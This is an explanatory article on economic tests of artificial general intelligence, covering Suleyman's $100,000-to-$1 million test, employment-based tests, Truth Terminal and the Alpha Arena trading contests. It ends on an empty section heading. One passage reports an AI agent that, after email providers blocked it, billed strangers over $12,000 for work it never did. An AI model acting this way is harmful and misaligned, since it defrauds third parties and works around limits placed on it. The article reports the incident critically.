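# Economic Tests of Artificial General Intelligence: Turning Capital into Profit and Doing Paid Work Unaided

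## Judging artificial intelligence by economic results

Economic tests of artificial general intelligence (AGI) judge an AI system by the money it earns or the paid work it does, rather than by its exam marks or conversation. Two proposals get most of the attention. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested in 2023 giving a system $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. These tests are appealing because money is easy to count and people mostly pay for work because they want it done. But the results are harder to interpret, because a business can fail for reasons that have little to do with the intelligence of whoever runs it.

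### AGI, agents and benchmarks

AGI means, roughly, an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's, but definitions differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, uses the term for AI that can do "most cognitive work as well as humans", including most of the valuable work that people do remotely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets a higher standard of "all or almost all cognitive tasks". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) list the mental abilities that a well-educated person commonly has. They write that they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and they do not offer their definition as a predictor of automation. A system could meet one of these definitions and miss another, so a claim that AGI has arrived is unclear unless it specifies the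 definition.

An AI model on its own takes an input, usually text, and produces an output. An agent is a model that someone has connected to tools such as a browser, an email account or a bank account and left to act over many steps. The model chooses an action, the software around it carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Agents differ in how many kinds of task they can do, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, calls generality. It describes a five-level scale of generality by the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, on which an agent at the top level can do every kind of human cognitive task. Running a shop takes a fair amount of generality, since the same agent has to choose stock, set prices and answer customers. Almost every economic test is a test of an agent, because a model without tools cannot do tasks such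 as sending an invoice, so a bad result may be due to the tools as much as the model.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, often exam questions, with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. Benchmarks are cheap to run and repeatable, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which scores often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. This gap is a major reason to judge systems by the money they make and the paid work they do instead.

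### From conversation to employment

The most famous test of machine intelligence is a test of conversation. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and put a game in its place. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to cause a mistake. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. (People often cite 70% as the pass mark. It comes from a separate prediction, that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.)

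Turing chose typed messages to separate a person's intellectual capacities from their physical ones. The interrogator may ask for a sonnet, a sum or a chess move. The players may brag about their strength or heroism, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations", so a machine could claim to be good at running a shop without having to run one.

Current systems do well at the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a randomised, controlled, three-party version. Interrogators took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for the human in 73% of games when its instructions gave it a persona to play. The result depends a good deal on those instructions. *Who are you?* (2026), a review of such experiments, notes that the older GPT-4 passed in only 49.7% of games with its best prompt, against 66% for human participants. The result also depends on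 the judges. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a study of the test in Finnish, points out that sociologists have long used the same format to see whether an outsider can pass as a member of a community. An employer can learn very little from these results about whether GPT-4.5 could keep a set of accounts.

Critics had raised similar objections well before machines began to pass the test. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, reports the usual objections that the test is too behavioural, too dependent on language and symbols, and cut off from the physical world. Another complaint is that fooling people is a skill of its own. Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, recalls that programs in the Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition, needed to imitate human typing errors to deceive the judges. Ng would instead have the judge design several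 days of work at a computer, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Neither the machine nor the human sees the task in advance, so developers cannot tune a system to it as they can to a published benchmark.

The idea of using jobs as the test dates back to at least 2005, when Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, published "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" and proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". In the passage that Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces, Nilsson requires programs to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The sample of jobs, from a list called America's Job Bank, includes paralegal, computer programmer,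 dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that this was far too difficult, and answered that since humans do all of those things, "human-level" has to mean being able to do them.

MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) records that Nilsson then relaxed the test, requiring only a demonstration that we can automate the jobs, not that anyone has done so. One of his reasons was that many present jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, rated the employment test the hardest of four it considered, above making coffee in an unfamiliar house and earning a university degree. It suggested putting the test into practice by listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each.

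Vocational exams were designed for people, and the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* warns that tests built to tell one human from another can mislead when a machine takes them. For example, an examiner who questions a trainee bookkeeper about tax rules does not check whether the trainee will remember on Tuesday what a client said on Monday, because there is no need to check this with a person.

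Tests also differ in how they weight jobs. Nilsson's fraction gives each job on the list the same weight. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, weights them by money in what he calls the "Economic Turing Test", which *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes. An agent passes for a given job if it does the job and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann's threshold for "transformative AI" is passing for half of all "money-weighted" jobs. The weighting can greatly change a machine's score. In an economy with two occupations, one paying $1 million a year in total wages and the other $9 million, a machine that can do only the first job scores 50% by Nilsson's count and 10% if the weights are total wages.

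### Three kinds of economic criterion

Economic criteria measure at least three different things, and people often slide from one to another without noticing.

A profit criterion scores a system on the money it ends with after being given some capital. The natural measure is the return multiple, final money divided by starting money, and Suleyman's target is a multiple of 10. A work-quality criterion compares a system's work with a professional's on tasks that people do for pay. Nilsson's test (after the concession), Mann's and Ng's are all of this kind. A realised-output criterion measures how much of the economy's production or income machines actually account for. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly separates definitions based on tasks or occupations from one based on measurable effects on the whole economy.

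An AI system can meet the work-quality criterion and fail the other two. In a hypothetical test, accountants compare 100 sets of monthly accounts prepared by an AI bookkeeper with sets that professionals prepared for the same firms, without knowing which is which. They rate the AI's work as good or better in 60 cases, a strong result by most work-quality criteria. The owner then gives the system $10,000 and tells it to run a bookkeeping business. It spends $6,000 on advertising, wins a few clients who pay $4,000 in total, and finishes the year with $8,000, a return multiple of 0.8. Meanwhile, almost every firm in the country keeps its human bookkeeper, because the owners want a person who will answer for mistakes.

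The opposite could easily happen. A less capable system might lose nearly every comparison with a professional and still make good money from market traders who have never had a bookkeeper and will pay a little for something better than just keeping their receipts. Or a million firms might use a system for rough drafts that their own staff correct. The system would then have a large realised output even though it cannot do the job unaided, and its maker would earn nothing from it if it were given away.

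In 2013, Frey and Osborne had a panel of machine-learning experts rate some 70 occupations, and the panel classed accountants as fully automatable, given enough data. Bessen and colleagues, writing for Brookings (2020), observe that nobody had fully automated the job then or seven years later. They take this as a warning against assuming that people will automate whatever they can. But they also doubt the panel's ratings, and if the experts overestimated the technology, the case is weaker evidence of a gap between ability and adoption than it seems.

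### What a test has to fix

To turn "Can it make money?" or "Can it do the job?" into a test, the tester has to settle at least the following details. A small change in any of them can turn a failure into a success.

- Starting resources. Cash is only part of this. A seller's account with five years of good reviews, or a list of past customers, may be worth more than the money.
- Permitted human help. Somebody usually has to open the bank account. "Unaided" can mean that people made no decisions, or that they did no work at all, and experimenters draw the line in different places.
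- Time allowed. Turning $100,000 into $1 million in one year is extraordinary. Over ten years it takes growth of about 26% a year, which is still very good but a different sort of achievement.
- Costs counted. A system that turns $10,000 into $12,000 has a return multiple of 1.2. If the experimenters paid $3,000 to run the model and left it off the books, the true figure is 0.9.
- Number of attempts. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of a lucky hit. Run 20 independent copies and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report of the best run alone would look like skill.
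- The human baseline, meaning the result that people get under the same conditions. The AI bookkeeper's 0.8 looks poor, but if human founders with the same $10,000 averaged 0.5, it would look rather good. GPT-4's 49.7% in the imitation game needs the same treatment, since real humans convinced the interrogators only 66% of the time.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that evaluation reports also record the system's version, the environment it worked in and how the testers drew out its performance. This is sound advice for economic tests in particular, because changing a model's tools can change what it can do.

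### Capability, deployment friction and market conditions

Suppose a test settles all of that and the AI bookkeeper still ends the year with $8,000. Any of three causes could produce that same balance. The AI may have lacked capability, so its accounts were bad and clients left. Or the accounts may have been fine, but a bank's identity check held up payments for months and prospective clients could not get permission to share their records with a machine. Here, deployment friction means obstacles of this sort, including legal liability and the slow pace at which organisations change. Or the work may have been good and unobstructed, but market conditions were poor because the town already had plenty of bookkeepers and each new client cost more in advertising than the client paid in fees. Those conditions would have hurt a human founder as well.

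Profits are just as ambiguous. A system may have made money because it was good at its job, because its owner's reputation brought it opportunities, or because demand was so strong that anybody would have done well.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, states the general objection to economic definitions of AGI: "economic value is not a cognitive property". A machine can displace a worker because it is cheap and runs at scale, even if it doesn't match human thought, and it can match human thought at things nobody pays for. Aguilera Briones also gives the best defence of economic definitions, which is that most people care about AGI because of its effect on work, so a definition tied to work measures what matters to them. Both points seem right. The defence applies when someone uses the result to forecast the labour market, and the objection applies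 when someone offers a profit as proof of general intelligence.

Capability and friction are not always easy to separate. A sceptical client's reluctance to share records is friction, but overcoming it is a skill that good human bookkeepers have. Passing an identity check is not a skill in the same sense, since a human founder only has to show a passport. A human baseline helps a great deal in accounting for market conditions, because the person and the machine pay the same advertising prices. It helps much less with friction, because the person never faces some of the obstacles.

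## Suleyman's test: turning $100,000 into $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman's "Modern Turing Test" is the best-known test that judges an AI system by whether it can turn capital into profit. Fortune (2023) reported the idea in June 2023, and Suleyman set it out himself the next month in *MIT Technology Review*, ahead of his book *The Coming Wave*. He was then running Inflection AI and now heads Microsoft AI. He has restated the test several times since, and the versions differ enough that a system could pass one and fail another.

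### The task

Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, proposes testing whether an AI can take $100,000 and carry out the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". In the book, the platform is Amazon, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*.

Suleyman described the steps in an interview, Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023). The AI researches online what people like and dislike, then invents a product. It negotiates the price and the blueprint with a manufacturer, perhaps in China. It lists the product on Amazon or a similar site, produces the marketing, and arranges dropshipping, in which the supplier sends each order straight to the customer so that the seller holds no stock. Suleyman thought the digital tools of 2023 could do all of this, but only with a lot of human intervention.

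Most of the steps are fairly ordinary, and GPT-4 could already draft a strategy and some advertising copy. The hard part is joining them up. Suleyman highlights the need for reliable memory, up-to-date data on things like components, and "hierarchical planning", which means breaking a goal into smaller goals that all serve the same end. For example, if the factory changes a part and the product gets heavier, the AI has to infer that postage will cost more, then decide whether to raise the price in a listing it wrote three weeks ago.

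Suleyman has given two quite different accounts of how much human help the test allows. In the article, a person may "approve various points", open the bank account and sign the contracts, while the AI does the work. When speaking to Marketplace, he mentioned only "a little bit of intervention where there are legal requirements". Unlike signing a customs form, turning down the AI's first five product ideas and approving the sixth more or less amounts to choosing the product.

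### Artificial capable intelligence

Suleyman proposed this as a test for what he calls artificial capable intelligence (ACI) rather than AGI. He writes that he wants to know whether the machine can have a meaningful impact in the world, not whether it is intelligent "as such". P2P Foundation's *Artificial Capable Intelligence* reproduces the book's definition of ACI as the point at which AI can achieve complex goals "with minimal oversight". Suleyman places ACI between today's AI and any runaway superintelligence.

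Suleyman preferred ACI as a goal because he thought the public debate had split between the AI already in people's phones and a speculative AGI due at "some hazy point in the future". That left out the systems he expected in between, which could upend the economy whether or not they were conscious or generally intelligent. Most business tasks need only a computer, so a system that passed the test could do much of a company's work under a small team of human managers. The same abilities would help someone to win an election or break into a rival's computers. He wanted the test to act as a warning and thought there should probably be a pause before anybody put such a system to work, but a system can pass the test only by being put to work.

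ACI is no more exact a term than AGI until someone specifies which goals count as complex and how much oversight counts as minimal. The $100,000 test makes ACI checkable. Suleyman told Marketplace that the dollar is just a "unit of measurement" of progress. Whether one profitable business would show that a system can pursue complex goals in general is a separate question. Suleyman seems to rank the test below some other achievements. According to *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), a set of notes on a podcast interview with him, he expects AI for science to be harder, because science requires new knowledge while businesses have plenty of records for an AI to learn from.

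### The 2026 version

In January 2026 Suleyman posted a much shorter version on X: "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" This wording comes from telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman*. Agarwal (2026) reported the post on 6 January in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*. Suleyman called ACI the next big milestone he was watching for "on our way to AGI".

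The 2026 version drops the retail platform and the time limit of a few months. As written, it would allow an agent to trade shares or cryptocurrency without ever designing a product or speaking to a manufacturer, which were skills the 2023 version was meant to test.

On the other hand, the word "legally" is a real improvement. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After email providers blocked the agent running on Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. If the strangers had paid, the agent would have made about 40 times its starting capital, compared with the 10 times that Suleyman's test requires.

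### Sales, profit or final balance

"Make $1 million" could mean $1 million in sales, $1 million in profit, or a final balance of $1 million. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* took it to mean profit, so the system would have to finish with $1.1 million, 11 times what it started with. "Turn it into $1M" suggests a final balance of $1 million, which is 10 times the starting amount and a profit of $900,000. Peter Diamandis, in *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, quotes Suleyman asking for a "10X return on investment", which people use in both senses. The difference between the profit and final-balance readings is small and would rarely change whether a system passes.

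A system could reach $1 million in sales while losing money. If it bought $20 notes at face value and sold them for $19 each, it would reach that total after about 52,600 notes and would have lost more than half of its $100,000.

A competent business can also pass the test if it is judged by total sales but fail if it is judged by final balance. Suppose an AI sells a desk lamp for $25, and each one costs $22 to make, deliver, advertise and list. Selling 40,000 lamps brings in $1 million, of which $120,000 is profit, so the AI finishes with $220,000, a return multiple of 2.2. That would be a good result for a new shop, but it is far short of tenfold. If the AI put all of its money into each batch of lamps and sold them all, its total sales would reach $1 million during the seventh batch, but its balance would take about 18 batches to reach $1 million.

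The best reading of the $1 million is as a final balance, because that matches the 2026 wording and is the hardest to inflate. Someone would still have to decide what any unsold stock is worth.

### The time limit

To multiply money by ten in *n* months, a system has to grow it by 10^(1/*n*) − 1 each month. That is about 115% a month over three months, 47% over six and 21% over twelve. On the three-month schedule the $100,000 becomes $215,000 after one month, $464,000 after two and $1 million after three.

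Physical products make this harder, because money spent on stock isn't available again until the stock sells. If a batch takes two months to make, ship and sell, there is time for only three in six months, and each has to bring back 2.15 times what the AI spent on it, after all costs. The third batch would have to bring in $1 million in two months, from a product that was unknown six months earlier. Dropshipping helps a lot, since the money goes mainly on advertising and can come back within days. A short time limit therefore favours businesses that hold no stock, however good the AI is at designing products.

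Without a time limit, the test is almost trivial. The electronics site Hackaday objected in 2023 that a spreadsheet script for picking mutual funds could make the same profit given enough time. At 7% a year, it would take 34 years. Read literally, the 2026 version would let that script pass. Hackaday also remarked that most people aren't intelligent by this measure. Very few people could turn $100,000 into $1 million in six months, so a system that failed the 2023 version might still be better at business than almost everyone.

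### Computing costs, hired help and repeated attempts

Suleyman doesn't say whether the system has to pay for its own computing. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, the agents used about $2,800 of computing over 72 hours and spent only $360 on everything else, so leaving out computing would hide most of the loss. Computing costs matter less at Suleyman's scale. Each of those agents cost about $133 a day, so running one for six months would cost roughly $24,000. That is a large share of the initial $100,000, but it would rarely turn a million-dollar success into a failure. Computing costs could do so if the developer ran hundreds of agents at once.

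Suleyman also doesn't say whether the AI may hire people. It presumably can to some extent, since the manufacturer has workers and he expects a system that passes to be able to "hire". But an AI could pay an experienced online retailer $60,000 to make every important decision, and choosing that person well is a much narrower skill than running the business.

Suleyman's test is much harder without a human director. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, compared his idea with HustleGPT, a trial in March 2023 in which GPT-4 had a budget of $100 and a person carried out its instructions. Ben Broca's company roughly reverses these roles. *AI助力"一人公司"崛起* (2026), an article on one-person companies from the Chinese site Sina Finance (新浪财经), reports that Broca makes the decisions while AI answers the email, writes and debugs the code, signs up new users and issues refunds. He founded the company alone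 in December 2025 to sell AI tools to entrepreneurs, and it has 10,000 paying customers and could take $10 million in revenue this year. The article also cites figures from the payments company Stripe, on whose platform the number of one-person businesses with over $1 million in annual revenue doubled between 2023 and 2025. If the test allowed one human director and counted sales, AI-assisted businesses would be passing it regularly.

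The number of attempts matters most in the 2026 version, which doesn't rule out gambling. A system with no skill could start with $100,000 and place fair bets until it had either $1 million or nothing. It would have a 10% chance of reaching $1 million, because fair bets keep the average outcome at $100,000. Ten such systems would produce one pass on average, and their backers would on average get back only the $1 million they put in. A single pass would therefore be weak evidence of skill unless the tester had announced the number of attempts beforehand and reported all of them.

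### Passes and forecasts

As of December 2026, nobody has documented a pass of the 2023 version. The nearest published trial with real money is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 AI-run businesses in the trial lost money. Each had $1,000 and about three days, so the trial was much smaller than Suleyman's test. Someone may have passed in private. A trader would have good reason to keep such a system secret, though an AI company would have just as good a reason to publicize it.

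Diamandis claims that an agent called Truth Terminal has already passed the test. The researcher Andy Ayrey launched the agent in mid-2024 to argue and joke on X, and the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. It began to promote a joke cryptocurrency that it had not created, and the total value of the coins rose above $800 million. The agent's wallet grew more than twentyfold, from $50,000 to more than $1 million, apparently in well under a year.

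The agent's case clearly fails the 2023 version of the test because it involved no retail platform, product or manufacturer. The claim is stronger under the 2026 wording, but still doubtful. The million was a market value, and selling a large holding of a joke coin tends to lower its price. The agent also had a famous investor's attention, which greatly helps anyone promoting a coin. Many other bots and coins have failed, so this one may have succeeded by luck. Diamandis doesn't say how closely Ayrey supervised the agent or who controlled the wallet.

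There is also good reason to ask for full accounts before believing a claim of automated profit. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged in a complaint that a company called Empire sold "automated" online stores for $10,000 to $125,000 and claimed to use AI to maximise revenue. According to the complaint, most buyers lost their whole investment, and Amazon and Walmart shut down nearly all of the stores for breaking their policies.

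Suleyman has made several forecasts with dates. Besides those in the article, the book and the podcast, he predicted ACI within "two to five years" in his summary of the book, Next Big Idea Club's *The Coming Wave*. The World Economic Forum (2024) also published a looser prediction of his about cheap systems. The table counts the years in each forecast from its publication date.

| Forecast | Published | Falls due |
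|---|---|---|
| A pass "could be as little as two years away" | July 2023 | July 2025 at the earliest |
| A pass with a few minor human interventions within a year | September 2023 | September 2024 |
| A pass with full autonomy, "probably" within three to five years | September 2023 | September 2026 to September 2028 |
| Cheap, possibly open-source systems that can run such a business within a decade | March 2024 | March 2034 |
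| A pass within about two years | December 2025 | December 2027 |

The book's one-year forecast has come due and appears to have been wrong, since no one has documented a pass. It was also the easiest version of the test, because it allowed some human help. The July 2023 statement gave only an earliest date, so it can't really fail. The forecast of full autonomy runs until September 2028. Suleyman put a pass about two years away in both July 2023 and December 2025, which is a reason to treat the 2027 date with some caution. But agents improved enormously between those two forecasts, so the second was much better supported.

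## What a profit shows about the system that earned it

Suppose somebody did document a pass of Suleyman's test. To get from "it made the money unaided" to "it is generally capable", one has to accept all of the following:

1. The starting capital grew into money that somebody could actually spend.
2. The system made the decisions that mattered.
3. Those decisions worked because they were good, not because of luck.
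4. The money came from people who got something for it, not from people the system had cheated or left with its bills.
5. A system that can make money this way can also do most other intellectual work.

Each claim can be false even when the others are true.

### Truth Terminal: whose money and whose decisions

Truth Terminal, the chatbot that Diamandis counts as a pass, acquired a fortune in cryptocurrency. Walker (2025), in *An AI became a crypto millionaire. Now it's fighting to become a person*, puts its peak value at $50 million in one place and $66 million in another. Either figure is at least 1,000 times the $50,000 in Bitcoin that Andreessen sent.

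The fortune came from gifts of a joke coin, not from growth in the Bitcoin, which Andreessen described as a "no-strings attached grant". In October 2024 an anonymous account replied to one of the bot's posts with a link to the new coin, GOAT, named after an obscene internet meme that the bot kept bringing up. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) also credits the coin to an anonymous developer. Investors in such coins often give a large amount to a public figure in the hope that he or she will promote the coin, and Ayrey told Walker that this is what happened. Strangers sent the bot GOAT, the bot and Ayrey praised it, the price rose, and more gifts arrived. The income was closer to an endorsement fee than to a return on capital, so the multiple of 1,000 is little evidence that the bot could turn capital into profit.

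Ayrey also made more of the decisions than the story suggests. The bot can't post without him. It produces several possible responses and he picks one. He says he tries to choose the one that best represents its intent. When GOAT appeared, he asked the model several times whether it endorsed the coin, then approved the post. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that he also controls the wallet. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* reports that he arranged a private sale of the bot's holdings of another coin.

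Ayrey told The Defiant that the bot "writes all of its own tweets", and his involvement probably didn't change the post that made the money, since every answer he sampled endorsed the coin. But he also chose among the bot's outputs during the months before, when its posts built the audience. Someone who tells only the best of five jokes will seem much funnier than someone who tells all five, and nobody has published the posts that Ayrey passed over. He seems unsure himself how to define the bot's role. In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he wonders whether "the agent" is the model, the ideas that it spread or the bot whose outputs he selects.

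### Luck

The 2026 version of Suleyman's test allows any legal way of making money, so a gambler with no skill can pass it about one time in ten, which is the best any betting system can do.

In a fair game, the average payout of every bet equals the stake, so no betting strategy can raise the average final balance above the $100,000 the gambler started with. Let *p* be the probability of finishing with at least $1 million. Since the final balance can't fall below zero, its average is at least *p* × $1,000,000. So *p* × $1,000,000 ≤ $100,000, and *p* is at most 1/10. Doubling the stake after every loss doesn't raise this limit, because a long enough losing streak uses up the money.

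A gambler can easily get close to the limit. On a European roulette wheel, a bet on three of the 37 numbers pays 11 to 1. A gambler who stakes $81,818 on three numbers and keeps the other $18,182 has a 3/37 chance, or 8.1%, of having $1 million after one spin. The stock market is slightly better than a fair bet, since shares tend to rise. If the average investment grew by 5% during the test, the limit would be 10.5% before fees.

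If ten developers each test a gambling system once, and each system has an independent 10% chance of passing, the probability of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If developers announce only passes, the public will probably hear of one even when none of them has built anything of value.

One pass favours skill over bold gambling by at most 10 to 1, because even a system that always passes is only ten times as likely to pass as a bold gambler. The chance that a system that passes is skilled also depends on how rare skill is among the entrants. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 entrants are certain to pass and the other 990 are bold gamblers. On average, 99 of the gamblers also pass, so only about 9% of those who pass are skilled. If everyone who passed tries again, about 10 gamblers remain alongside the 10 skilled systems. After a third round, about one gambler remains, so a system that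 has passed three times in a row is about 91% likely to be skilled.

Even a skilled system would sometimes fail the test. If it passed 40% of its attempts, it would average four passes in ten, while a bold gambler with a 10% chance of passing each time would have only a 1.3% chance of four or more. Repeated runs can therefore reveal skill even in a system that usually fails, provided that the tester reports all ten.

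The runs also have to be independent. If ten copies of a model all buy Bitcoin in the same week, they have effectively made one bet, and how skilled they all appear will depend on the same price movement.

### Alpha Arena

The best-known public contest of this kind is Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1. In its first season, which began on 18 October 2025, six models each had $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency for 17 days. They traded perpetual futures, which are contracts for betting on whether a price will rise or fall, and could borrow to make bets of up to 20 times their stake. At that level of borrowing, a 45% rise in a coin's price multiplies the stake of a model that bet on a rise by ten, and a 5% fall wipes it out.

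The returns below come from Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

| Model | Return after 17 days |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% |

Together the six turned $60,000 into about $43,000. There is little reason to think that Qwen won by trading better, though Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reported the outcome as a Chinese victory.

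The results had looked much more impressive after ten days, when Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. For *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) wrote a program that traded the same coins at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. About 10% of its simulated runs did as well as the best model had done by then. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do that well is about 47%. The market then turned and the models started losing money, which supported the point that their early profits could have been luck.

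Nof1 set every model to its highest level of reasoning except Qwen3-Max, the eventual winner, according to its report *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. This makes the ranking look even less like a ranking of intelligence.

The next season, which began in November 2025, was a fairly good test of whether the first season's results reflected lasting skill. Eight models traded contracts tied to US technology shares for two weeks in four contests, in one of which they could see their rivals' results. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models lost about a third of the money overall. The best result came from Grok 4.20, a later version of a model that had lost 45% in the first season. Qwen, which had won the first season with 43 trades, made 1,418 in the contest that Grok 4.20 won with 158.

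Other contests had much the same results. ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle counted 11 of them. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two, so anyone who looked only at the winners would conclude that AI can trade. In a separate HKU Business School trial on live currency markets, the models' results ranged from a 9.9% gain to a 15.1% loss and did not fully match their scores on the school's earlier reasoning tests.

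The models in Alpha Arena made their own trades. Every few minutes, each one received prices and its account balance, then chose the coin, the direction, the size of the bet and when to get out. People had chosen nearly everything else, including the exchange, the six coins, the data and the instructions. In trial runs before the launch, the models traded so often that fees used up their gains. Nof1 rewrote the instructions to require an exit plan for every trade and to encourage fewer, larger bets. This is good advice that a human beginner might have had to lose a lot of money to learn. The models can fairly be called unaided from the first official trade onwards, but they had help before that.

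All of these models date from 2025. According to Sina, the next season had not started by late November 2026. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg in the article that ThinkAdvisor republished, "LLMs can't really make money by themselves". That was a reasonable reading of the two rounds, but the rounds are weak evidence about the much stronger models available now.

### Narrow skill

Repeated runs can rule out luck, but they can't show that a skill is general. For example, a short program could buy a coin on one exchange for $100.00 and sell it on another for $100.20 after fees, earning 0.2% per round trip. If it reinvested everything, it would need about 1,150 round trips to multiply its money by ten, which would take under four months at ten a day. The program would keep passing the test for as long as the price gap lasted, even though it couldn't do other tasks, such as writing a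 polite email.

A large profit doesn't show that the system that earned it is AGI either. Search engines have earned enormous sums from advertising, but *Pathways to AGI* points out that nobody has ever described one as AGI.

Suleyman's 2023 version rules out a program that only compares prices, because the system must invent a product, bargain with a factory and sell to strangers. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) praise the idea for its focus on a complex, multi-step task that people value. They also call it narrower than OpenAI's definition, and it clearly is. Running an online shop well takes perhaps a dozen skills, which don't include teaching a child to read music or finding the error in a proof.

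Morris and colleagues separate how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. Their "Competent AGI" has to match the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks, and they suggest that this level fits Suleyman's idea best. The match seems poor, because the $100,000 test requires far more skill than the median adult has, but in a single line of work. A system could reach Competent AGI without coming close to a tenfold return, and one that made the return could still be very bad at most other tasks.

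Truth Terminal is a good example of the second possibility. Ayrey told CIP that it "speaks like a teenage boy, but it reasons like a toddler". But it was very good at getting attention, which happened to be worth a lot of money in the joke-coin market of late 2024.

### What a failure shows

Failing the test is even weaker evidence about a system's general intelligence than passing it. Humans are the standard example of general intelligence, and nearly all of them would fail. For many years, figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics have shown about a fifth of new business establishments closing within a year and about half within five. Survival is also much easier than passing Suleyman's test, since many shops stay open for decades without ever multiplying their owner's money by ten, let alone in a few months.

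According to ThinkAdvisor, most actively managed funds do worse than the broad market, so when most of the models in a trading arena fail to beat it, they fall short in the same way as most professional fund managers.

Failing the test is weak evidence against general capability if few generally capable people could pass it. Suppose one such person in 100 could pass, and an equally capable AI had the same 1% chance. The AI would fail 99% of the time, while an incapable system would fail every time. A tester who initially thought a system was 50% likely to be generally capable should lower that estimate only to 49.7% after seeing it fail.

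How a system loses money can reveal much more than its final balance. In Nof1's early trials, the instructions said that prices were listed from newest to oldest, but several models read them in the opposite order and mistook rising prices for falling ones. A small version of Qwen bought at $4,463.70 and planned to sell after a 0.5% gain, which it calculated as $4,477.47 instead of about $4,486. It later noticed the mistake, but hesitated and kept the position instead of taking the profit. A competent human trader would rarely make such errors, so they are stronger evidence of weak ability than a bad fortnight in the market.

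An easier target would make failure more informative. If 80% of human founders could finish a year with more money than they started with, and a system failed to do so in ten separate attempts, it would be hard to attribute those failures to the difficulty of business.

### Competition

Suleyman's test also gets harder to pass as more systems become capable of passing it. Suppose a new kind of desk lamp can earn $9 million in profit this year, split equally among copies of one system. Each copy needs a profit of $900,000 to turn $100,000 into $1 million, so ten copies can all pass. If there are eleven, each makes about $818,000 and they all fail, although none has become less capable.

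In practice the result would be worse, because the copies would cut their prices to win customers from each other and the $9 million would shrink. Financial markets work the same way. A program that buys a coin where it is cheap and sells it where it is expensive pushes the two prices together, so a few rivals running the same program can close the gap completely. Sina describes Nof1's view that markets, unlike games with their fixed rules, become harder as the agents in them improve.

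A tenfold return in a few months usually depends on seeing an opportunity that others have missed, which not everyone can do. The supply of opportunities isn't fixed, since people with more money and cheaper goods will want new things, and a truly capable system would respond to the crowd of lamp sellers by inventing a different product. But copies of the same model, given the same information, may well invent the same one.

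So a profit measures a system's ability relative to its competitors at the time. The first system to master online retail might pass the test easily in March, and a better one might fail in December because thousands of shops were already using the first. A series of failures could even mean that the ability had become common.

Competition also affects which results become public. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argued in a blog post quoted by ThinkAdvisor that when trading agents start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while". The results of public contests therefore probably understate what the best private systems can do.

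### Deception and costs left to others

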